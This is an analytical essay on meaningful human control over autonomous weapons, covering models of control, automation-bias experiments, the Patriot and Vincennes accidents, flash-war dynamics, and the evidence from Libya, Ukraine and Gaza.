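*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it is capable of and that others may rightly blame them for what it does. That person need not be present at the strike. A driver may be too drunk to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

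The same person has to meet both halves of the condition. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody intends harm, but no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

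Tracking leaves open the difficult question of whose reasons count. On their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control, since the weapon serves the commander's bad reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is about AI agents rather than weapons, describes a rival view on which a system must respond to reasons that justify an act, not just to its user's motives. On that view, the ruler who turns an obedient swarm on his own city lacks meaningful control. The first account seems more useful here because it keeps misuse separate from loss of control. It also implies that a weapon must meet other requirements besides meaningful human control.

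The same work distinguishes immediate intentions from more distant ones. A system can follow the first and still defeat the second, as when a weapon strikes something that fits its target profile but that the commander would not want hit. For this reason, Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, calls tracking a form of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on the right human goals and values.

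Kozlovski adds that reasons do not always favour one action. Suppose an army can destroy a bridge now, at some risk to people living nearby, or tonight, at greater risk to its own pilots. Both choices may be lawful, and there may be no fact about which is better. A system left to choose cannot be following the balance of human reasons, because that balance does not favour either option. A person could at least make the choice and take responsibility for it.

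### Five levels of control

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, doubt that one formula can suit every weapon. Control must do three things, in their view. It must let people catch mistakes that the machine would make, keep someone criminally responsible for unlawful attacks, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. How much control this needs depends on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), they adapted a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

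1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within goals set at activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could permit level 3 or 4 for particular weapons and uses, but only by international agreement. Level 3 might be enough for a target that people had already chosen during planning, when the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be enough in a desert or on the high seas, if no civilians are there. Level 4 is for certain defensive systems. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, which is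 a reason for more human control. Level 5 is ruled out, except for missions so confined in space and time that people have in effect chosen the targets.

Such a default matters most for weapons nobody has thought of yet. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, states may not use a new weapon at level 3 or 4 until they have agreed on an exception. By contrast, the ICRC's 2021 proposal would prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and permit the rest within limits.

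### Limits on target, area, duration and situation

Those limits cover the type of target, where and for how long armies may use the weapon, and in what situations. They give people some control before launch, even if there is none afterwards.

The following invented figures illustrate how limiting a weapon's search area reduces the number of civilian vehicles exposed to it. A loitering munition flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes, looking for military lorries. It can reach 50 km in any direction, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. If its operators confine it to a circle with a radius of 5 km, the area is about 79 square kilometres. If there is one civilian vehicle that looks like a military lorry for every 5 square kilometres, the number exposed falls from about 1,570 to about 16.

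An object is "exposed" if the munition could reach it, whether or not it is hit. If the munition's sensor covers a strip 1 km wide, it can search at most 50 square kilometres in half an hour, so it may pass over about ten look-alikes whether or not it is confined. The smaller circle therefore does not by itself make the flight safer, but a crew might be able to inspect its 79 square kilometres with a camera drone and move the circle away from a village. They would have no realistic chance of doing this over 7,850 square kilometres.

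The crew's check of the area then goes out of date. A civilian lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers 30 km in half an hour, so vehicles that were far outside the circle at launch can be inside it before the munition runs out of fuel. In a five-minute flight, the lorry could cover only 5 km. A limit on flight time therefore reduces how much the area can change after the crew has checked it.

Restricting the type of target also helps, because a profile that fits only air-defence radars will not fit a farmer's lorry. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that an enemy can drive a mobile radar from an empty field to the edge of a school or hospital. The radar is still the right type of target, but an attack on it may now be disproportionate. A limit on the situation, such as a rule that the weapon may operate only where there are no civilians, can help prevent such an attack.

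### Applying the tests

Horowitz and Scharre consider a ship's defence gun to be under meaningful control because the crew sets the rules of engagement, activates the gun and can turn it off. By their count, at least 30 countries had such supervised defences in 2015. ICRAC's demand for time to deliberate would exclude them, which seems too strict for a gun shooting at missiles over open water.

But supervision may contribute less here than it appears to. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that some attacks come too fast for a person to follow, and suggest a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. Much of the control comes from the type of target and the setting, since few civilian objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile. The same off switch would be much less reassuring if the crew left the gun on automatic beneath a busy air route.

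A fire-and-forget missile fails any test that requires a way to abort, but Amoroso and Tamburrini put it at level 1 if a person picked the target. They give the same level to several missiles fired together at a specific line of tanks, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

They are more doubtful about the British Brimstone missile in the mode that searches a "kill box" and attacks what it finds there. Because the missile cannot loiter, the operator must believe that there are valid targets in the box, but the operator does not choose which vehicle to hit. This was a problem for the Royal Air Force in Afghanistan, where an early version of Brimstone could operate only in its autonomous mode, which the rules of engagement did not allow. The air force had the missiles modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

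A swarm is harder to fit into any of the schemes. If 200 drones attacked 200 vehicles in ten minutes, an officer who had to approve every attack would have three seconds for each. The officer might reasonably treat the vehicles as a single target if they formed one column on one road, but Roff and Moyes would want separate judgements about separate attacks if the vehicles were scattered across a district.

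Amoroso and Tamburrini's default of level 1 or 2 would therefore achieve little if the drones kept to that pace. For the default to work, an army would have to slow the swarm down or find many more people to choose targets. Either change would remove the saving in labour that worried Russell, and with it much of the military appeal of swarms, so armies are likely to resist this rule more than most others.

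Horowitz and Scharre compare two cases that help in judging whether an officer who approves one target in a few seconds has meaningful control. In the first, a person presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. In the second, a fighter pilot has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft that is too far away to see, relying only on sensors and computers. They say that only the pilot has meaningful control. Both people act quickly and depend on machines, but the pilot also knows about the mission, the missile and the likely targets, and can use that knowledge to decide not to fire.

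So a few seconds can be enough if the officer did most of the thinking beforehand, but not if the officer is seeing the target for the first time and has only the machine's recommendation. Kakko describes a person in a box who can only answer yes or no to a computer's suggestions, and who will tend to agree unless there is some reason for doubt. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this worse. If the officer could not have noticed anything that would have led to a refusal, the approval at level 3 gives no more control than level 5.

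### Whether the term is too vague for law

Critics say that a phrase people can apply so differently has no place in a treaty. Even Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase might be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", or might lead states to think that naming the problem had solved it.

Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" signals that states must decide how much control is enough. They regard this as a political choice that a technical definition cannot settle. They also argue that relying on existing law does not avoid vagueness, because a state can interpret "attack" so broadly that an attack involves almost no human judgement.

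This reply is fair, since the law of war already forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions without setting a numerical threshold for either. But lawyers and armies have argued over those words for decades, and over "meaningful" for much less time. A treaty that used the phrase without defining it would probably let each state keep its current practice and call it meaningful.

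The graded scheme is more definite, though not easy to settle. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini would have allowed level 4 for systems that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. By 2021 they would have allowed it only for defences aimed exclusively at objects. A ship's gun firing at a crewed aircraft could qualify under the first wording but probably not under the second. If two specialists who agree with each other changed the limit in two years, negotiations among more than a hundred states will be slow. Still, the dispute is over where to set the limit, and a treaty can specify that.

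### Control with nobody in the loop

A more fundamental challenge is the argument that nobody needs to watch the weapon at all. The Dutch government has argued for control in a "wider loop", which commanders exercise when they plan an attack. The lawyer Mark Roorda similarly proposed that NATO's targeting procedures could keep an autonomous weapon under sufficient control if commanders followed them properly. Wood argues that if people set the weapon's targets and operating limits, and a particular person decides to deploy it, the weapon can extend that person's will even after people can no longer reach it.

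Wood compares it to a smart office thermostat that adjusts the temperature to suit its owner, who can change the settings only in the morning. The owner forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit, and the thermostat makes the room too cold for him. Wood says the thermostat was under control throughout, and that the owner was at fault for not thinking ahead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance, but they object that procedures do not guarantee understanding. Before launching an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its accuracy, how well it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether anyone could deactivate it quickly, and how well trained its operators are. They doubt that commanders can currently do all this reliably, or that they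 will always feel responsible for the result.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in which a commander controls an outcome if some available order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not come about without that order. To know that this condition holds, the commander must be confident that the real battlefield will resemble the one in the plan. There is less reason for that confidence the longer the weapon flies and the more crowded and changeable the area is. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that limits set at launch are enough for meaningful control only if they are very tight.

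The thermostat example is convincing partly because its limits are very tight. It affects one room, and the owner could have listed everyone who would be in it that day. The same goes for a munition confined for half an hour to 79 square kilometres of sea that its crew has just searched and found to contain only enemy warships. Wood seems right that control can be meaningful with nobody in the loop in these cases. If the crew sends the same munition over 79 square kilometres of farmland and villages, with 16 look-alikes and more on the roads, the limits on area and time are the same, but the crew can no longer say what the munition will hit.

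## How control is lost in use

An army can set sensible limits on a weapon and still lose control of it in the field. The weapon may misidentify a civilian vehicle as a military one, and the person supervising it may miss the error or notice it too late. Opposing weapons may also react to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Accidents usually combine several failures, as they have in air defence.

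### Profiles that match the wrong thing

A target profile only approximates what counts as a lawful target. No sensor can determine who is in a vehicle or what they are about to do, so some unlawful targets will match the profile.

Operators can lose control of a weapon even if it uses no AI. The operators of the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend warships, set limits on features such as speed and angle of approach, and the guns fire at whatever falls within them. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* points out that this includes friendly objects, so a gun can destroy one without malfunctioning.

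A profile that works in testing can also fail in use because conditions have changed, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Schraagen gives the example of self-driving cars, which companies have tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona. A human driver knows what pigeons on a road will do, but a car without this knowledge may brake hard and cause a rear-end collision. War changes conditions far more than a move to a rainier city. Smoke covers the roads, soldiers drive captured vehicles, and families flee in whatever transport they can find. Lindsay, a contributor to the same book, calls AI "an economic product of peace" because it relies on plentiful data and stable judgements that war destroys.

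Schraagen concludes that AI drones tested in peacetime are not robust enough for war. That seems too strong, since he also cites a report that Ukraine has used drones that find and attack military objects on their own. An army may accept a fragile weapon if it hits enough of the enemy. But error rates measured in peacetime are a poor guide to error rates in battle.

### How an accurate recogniser can pick mostly civilians

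A recogniser that performs as well in war as in testing can still select many civilian targets. Suppose a weapon searches an area containing 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones (the figures are invented). If its recogniser detects 99% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones, it will flag about 10 of each, so about half its targets will be civilian.

The general formula is:

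civilian share of targets = (C × f) ÷ (C × f + M × d)

Here C and M are the numbers of civilian and military vehicles, f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. If f rises from 1% to 5%, the recogniser flags 50 civilian vehicles and the same 10 military ones, so about five in six of its targets are civilian.

A test could easily hide this problem. If engineers try the recogniser on 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, and it flags 495 of the military vehicles and five of the civilian ones, they can truthfully report that it is 99% accurate and that only 1% of its targets were civilian. The recogniser is just as accurate on the real road, but civilian vehicles there outnumber military ones 100 to one.

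Better detection would hardly lower the civilian share of targets, because the recogniser already finds nearly all the military vehicles. To bring that share down to one target in 20, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.05%, or one civilian vehicle in 1,900. Checking each vehicle twice with the same recogniser may not achieve this, because a crane lorry mistaken for a missile launcher the first time will probably be mistaken for one again.

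### Deception and hijacking

An enemy can deliberately make recognition harder. Armies used inflatable tanks in the Second World War to fool human observers, and decoys can also fool sensors. If a recogniser relies on an irrelevant feature, as the wolf classifier relied on snow, an enemy may be able to fool it with a pattern that a person would ignore.

Disguise may be worse for civilians than decoys, which mainly waste weapons, because an army whose enemy moves soldiers in ordinary lorries will be tempted to widen its target profile. If the wider profile raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the disguise has indirectly put 40 more of every 1,000 civilian vehicles on the target list.

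Decoys fool people too, but a soldier who has wasted a missile on an inflatable tank can warn the rest of the unit. Drones that share target-recognition software will keep mistaking the same kind of decoy for a tank until someone changes the software.

In a cyberattack, an intruder interferes with the weapon's own software or communications and might change the target profile, give the weapon a false position or lock out its operators. A weapon given misleading evidence still applies its owner's target profile, but a hijacked weapon may apply one that its owner never chose. The operators' screens may look normal in both cases.

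Protection against hijacking can conflict with the ability to intervene. A radio link that lets the crew recall a weapon also gives an intruder a possible way in. A weapon with no link is harder to hijack after launch, but its crew cannot stop it. Designers can make the link more secure, but a recall command always requires some channel.

### What a supervisor can catch

Armies often rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. How much this helps depends on how many false alarms the person recognises. Suppose a careful supervisor catches 80% of them and a hurried one catches 20%, and both approve every real military vehicle. The table shows how many civilian vehicles the weapon would still attack, and what share of all its attacks that would be.

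| Supervisor | 1% false-alarm rate | 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 civilian vehicles (50%) | 50 civilian vehicles (83%) |
| Hurried, catches 20% | 8 (45%) | 40 (80%) |
| Careful, catches 80% | 2 (17%) | 10 (50%) |

The hurried supervisor makes little difference, while the careful one makes a large difference. But even with the careful supervisor, the worse recogniser would attack as many civilian vehicles as the better recogniser would with no supervisor.

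The two columns are also linked, because more false alarms are likely to mean less careful checks. The better recogniser produces about 20 alerts and the worse one about 60, so a supervisor with ten minutes to check them has 30 seconds per alert with the better recogniser and ten seconds with the worse one.

Automation bias further reduces how often people catch the machine's errors. It leads them to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (errors of omission).

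### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people respond to a machine's advice in a simple military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

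Each person did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After answering, they received a recommendation in eight of the nine conditions, and could change their answer. The adviser was supposedly either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right.

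People changed their answers 23% of the time when they could. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

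These figures measure deference to both good and bad advice, so they don't directly measure automation bias. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), came closer to measuring the bias itself. In May 2025, it gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To see who followed bad advice, it used only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

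Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

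The difference is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training explains it. The cadets were volunteers, and they scored 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure may be misleading. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but 516 cadet trials is about the number expected if they had kept every easier round with AI advice. If they did, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer might have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

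Neither experiment reproduced a long shift or the knowledge that a mistake would kill someone. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces remains limited. In older studies that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more errors from this bias with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore be less ready for a weapon to fail when it usually performs well.

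### Too little time and too many targets

A supervisor who distrusts the machine still needs time to investigate. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz describes how the ATLAS software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. She argues that such systems limit what operators can know and think through, as well as how long they have to decide. An operator can remove an item from the list, but may have no independent way to check why it is there or what the software has missed.

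Automation also encourages armies to use fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to do targeting work with about 20 people. A cell with comparable performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed more than 2,000. If the smaller team handles the same number of targets, each person is answerable for about 100 times as many. Some of the eliminated work was surely clerical, but some may have been checking.

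Jamming a weapon's radio link can cut off its human supervisor completely. A weapon that needs approval for each attack then cannot attack, but one that attacks unless someone objects can continue, because the supervisor can no longer object. Requiring approval is safer for bystanders, but it lets the enemy disable the weapon by jamming it, so an army that expects jamming has a military reason not to require approval.

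### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system for shooting down aircraft and incoming missiles. An operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) recounts its history in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the US Army's air defences.

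The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. False alarms mattered less to Safeguard's designers because they expected it to be used only in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army had moved the same logic into conditions nobody had designed it for, which is a form of distribution shift.

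The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception, and crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent. It then gave operators less training and staffed crews with less experienced people.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing the two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to The Register (2004), the British Ministry of Defence found that the Tornado's identification signal had failed. It also described the American troops as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology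 and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before Patriot fired. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on the radar. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18, and the missile killed its pilot, Nathan White.

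An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley had warned about such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992. A general described the operators' work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to keep them alert.

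Human approval did not reliably prevent these mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, nevertheless concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. These findings are compatible if a greater role means checking the machine's identification against other evidence, since an extra approval step alone would have achieved little.

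Patriot also illustrates the base-rate problem. It destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, as Boese reported in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, so two of its 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties during the campaign, which puts the error rate at about one in 20,000, far lower than the 1% in the invented example. The true rate was higher, because many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery. Even so, mistakes made up a large share of the engagements because enemy missiles were so much rarer than friendly aircraft.

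The Army later taught crews to question the system and increased oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### The Vincennes and the false alarm of 1983

Operators can also do harm by distrusting a machine that is right. The US Navy's Aegis system automates air defence much as Patriot does, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that the Navy's training and staffing favoured human judgement. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people.

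Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. A correct reading is of limited use if a frightened crew cannot easily find or interpret it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces both the Vincennes and Patriot disasters partly to how the armed forces developed and bought their software.

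The Vincennes incident is evidence against the assumption that an attack is safer when a person can overrule the machine. It was not a loss of control in the strict sense, because the ship's missiles hit the aircraft the crew meant to hit.

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly overruled a warning system that reported the launch of five US nuclear missiles. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Petrov knew the satellite system was new and thought that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Petrov called the operators of ground radars, who saw nothing, and told his superiors that the warning was false. He later said there had been a 50% chance that it was real.

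Petrov and the Vincennes crew both trusted their own judgement over the machine's output. But Petrov had a few minutes and a second source of information, whereas the crew were in the middle of a battle. A supervisor is more likely to catch a machine's mistake if they have evidence from another source.

### When machines react to each other

Each side may test its weapons thoroughly and still not know how they will behave against the other side's weapons. Scharre calls the worst outcome a "flash war", after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That day, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered most of their losses. The traders using the programs had not intended a crash.

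A similar spiral could develop in combat. In a simplified example, two fleets of armed drones face each other, and each answers any attack with twice as many shots as it received. One drone fires a single shot by mistake. If each response takes two seconds, the tenth comes after 20 seconds and consists of 1,024 shots. If a commander had to spend five minutes approving each response, the fleets would take 50 minutes to reach that point, and either side could stop before then.

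Whether the fighting grows depends on both sides' rules for returning fire. Suppose one fleet returns three shots for each one it receives, while the other returns one for every two. Each full exchange multiplies the firing by 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, so the fighting grows even though the second fleet fires less than it receives. Engineers on either side could calculate this only if they knew the enemy's rule, which the enemy will probably keep secret.

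Scharre thinks competition could push armies away from human control even if they would rather keep it. He recalls Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking what the United States would do if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. Scharre also notes that a soldier can follow an ambiguous order, such as to use force in self-defence without starting a war, but he is cautious about assuming that a machine would understand what is at stake.

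The comparison with financial markets has limits, some of which suggest that losing control is worse in war. Stock exchanges can use circuit breakers to halt trading for everyone and can cancel trades afterwards, but no authority can suspend a battle for both armies or reverse the deaths it causes.

Other differences make a flash war less likely. Weapons have to travel and eventually run out of ammunition. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes six minutes to cover 10 km, which may give a commander time to react. Two-second exchanges are plausible between forces already at close range, but not between distant bases. Scharre also expects machine warfare on this scale to take decades to develop, and he cites no flash war that has happened. The danger is plausible in principle, but its likelihood is unknown.

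### Where automation can be safer than people

People also make deadly mistakes with weapons. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* cites some estimates that attribute up to 20% of wartime casualties to friendly fire. Supporters of automation can reasonably argue that a machine does not panic, and that testing, narrow use and automatic shut-off could make some weapons safer than a tired or frightened crew.

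The evidence for this is strongest for missile defence. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators would be overwhelmed if they tried to manage every interception. In 2003, Patriot destroyed every Iraqi missile it fired at. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that Patriot and Aegis have been widely regarded as successful since the late 1980s, despite the disasters.

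This record shows that the machines can do a job that people could not do fast enough, but not that they make fewer identification mistakes, since nobody ran the same missions with human crews for comparison. Schraagen notes that crews use close-in naval guns only as a last resort, and against objects rather than people. We can therefore infer little from the guns' record about a weapon that seeks out and attacks lorries on a busy road.

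An automatic shut-off would help most with errors that grow over time. In the example of the two drone fleets, a rule that either fleet must wait for a person after the third response would stop the exchange at eight shots. But an enemy could attack during the pause, so armies may be reluctant to adopt the rule. A shut-off can also fail if the crew doesn't understand it. Putting Patriot's launchers on standby was meant to prevent another accident, but an officer misunderstood or forgot what "ready" would do and caused one.

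Testing can provide good evidence about common errors, but rare ones require many more trials. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if no errors occur in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the recogniser flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,900, engineers would need to test it on about 5,700 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

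Restricting where a weapon is used can prevent more false alarms than improving its recogniser. If the army keeps the original recogniser, with its 1% false-alarm rate, but uses it where there are 10 civilian vehicles instead of 1,000, the expected number of false alarms falls from 10 to 0.1. The army would need to know that the other 990 vehicles were absent and would stay away until the weapon had finished.

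## What recent wars show

Patriot and Aegis crews fire at aircraft and missiles, but in Libya, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, armies have used automated systems to help attack vehicles, buildings and people on the ground. The software did a different job in each war, and the quality of the evidence for this varies greatly.

### Libya, 2020

Two sentences in a 548-page UN document are the main source for the claim that an autonomous weapon has already killed people. In 2020, forces loyal to Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's fighters, who had been attacking Tripoli. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by the panel monitoring the UN Security Council's arms embargo, describes how drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The panel added that operators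 had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. The panel did not describe any particular attack by one, and gave no date, place or victim. The first sentence contains the word "or", so it would be true even if remotely piloted drones had carried out every strike. The second sentence is about how the weapons were programmed, and so about what they could do. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, a centre for military law at West Point, also points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

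Some readers thought the next paragraph of the panel's account reported deaths. The Verge, in an article that the ICRC reprints in its casebook, applied the phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces. In the panel's text, the phrase directly follows a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems. The panel wrote that "these" suffered casualties even when their crews used them in a passive, camera-based mode to avoid jamming, a description that fits only the Pantsirs.

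The footnote for this part of the account by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, the panel's own work and social media commentary. It does not indicate which of them supports the passage about autonomous weapons. The annex on the Kargu-2 consists of one infographic. The panel's finding about supply was firmer. On 27 May 2020 it identified the Kargu-2 as equipment that Turkey had transferred in breach of the embargo. Turkey might have been able to say how the drones were used, but the panel complained that Turkey had not answered questions about its arms shipments in any detail.

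Operators can use the Kargu-2 either manually or autonomously, according to KPBS (2021), so its design alone does not show whether any attack in Libya was autonomous. Its maker, STM, denied that it could strike autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). There are at least three possibilities for any Kargu-2 attack in Libya. A pilot may have steered the drone all the way, picked a target and let the drone finish the attack, or sent it to look for anything that matched a profile. Only the last would make it an autonomous weapon. Even then, people would have decided to launch it and chosen the profile and the area.

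The same embargo table lists a better candidate, an Israeli radar-hunting munition called the Harpy, which attracted much less attention. The panel identified one on 6 April 2020. The Harpy was built to select its own targets, so there is little doubt that it can. But the panel described no attack by a Harpy either, so its presence in Libya does not show that one killed anybody.

### Ukraine and Russia

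Jamming has given both Ukraine and Russia a practical reason to let drones finish attacks by themselves. A pilot normally steers a small explosive drone by watching video from its camera. Jammers near the target can drown out the radio signal, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends, so the link is most likely to fail in the last seconds. One remedy is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which no radio jammer can affect, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. The other is terminal guidance, which in outline works like this:

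1. The pilot finds a target on the screen and marks it.
2. The drone's computer stores what the marked part of the picture looks like.
3. In each new frame, the computer looks for the closest match and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on.

A drone of this kind is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target, but the pilot still loses some control. If a child runs up to the lorry after the link has failed, the pilot cannot see the child or call off the attack. The tracking software may also switch from the marked lorry to a similar one beside it, especially in smoke.

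The farther the jamming reaches, the longer a drone has to fly without its pilot. If the enemy can jam a drone within 500 metres of the target, a drone flying at 100 km/h has to cover the last 18 seconds without its pilot, who can probably see the target before the link fails. If the enemy can jam it within 10 km, it has to fly without its pilot for six minutes, and the pilot is unlikely to have a target on the screen to mark before the link fails. The army then has to give up the attack, use a cable, send the drone to fixed coordinates, or let it look for a target itself.

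A drone that can follow a target may need no new hardware to choose one. If software that recognises tanks does the marking in step 1, the same drone becomes an autonomous weapon. The report about Ukrainian drones that Schraagen cites is some evidence that this has happened, but it doesn't show how often armies let drones choose targets or how often the drones choose wrongly.

How much terminal guidance appears to improve hit rates depends on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones (again, the figures are invented), and jamming or faults bring down 50 before the pilots find a target. The other 50 lock on, and 35 hit. The manufacturer can truthfully report a hit rate of 70%, although only 35% of the drones launched hit something. A comparison with unguided drones is fair only if both figures count from the same point and come from places with similar jamming. Either way,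 a drone that destroys a marked ambulance counts as a hit. Hit rates measure how well drones reach a target that someone or something has marked, so they don't show how well drones choose their own targets.

### Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute concerns software used before anyone launched a weapon. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 identified only by initials.

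According to these sources, Lavender was meant to mark all suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. +972 Magazine reported that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, and did not require them to check thoroughly why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source told Abraham that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp". This source would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to check only that the person was male.

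The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system, so the only public evidence is the insiders' testimony and the military's denial. The testimony is detailed and comes from several people, but they are anonymous and nobody has published the lists.

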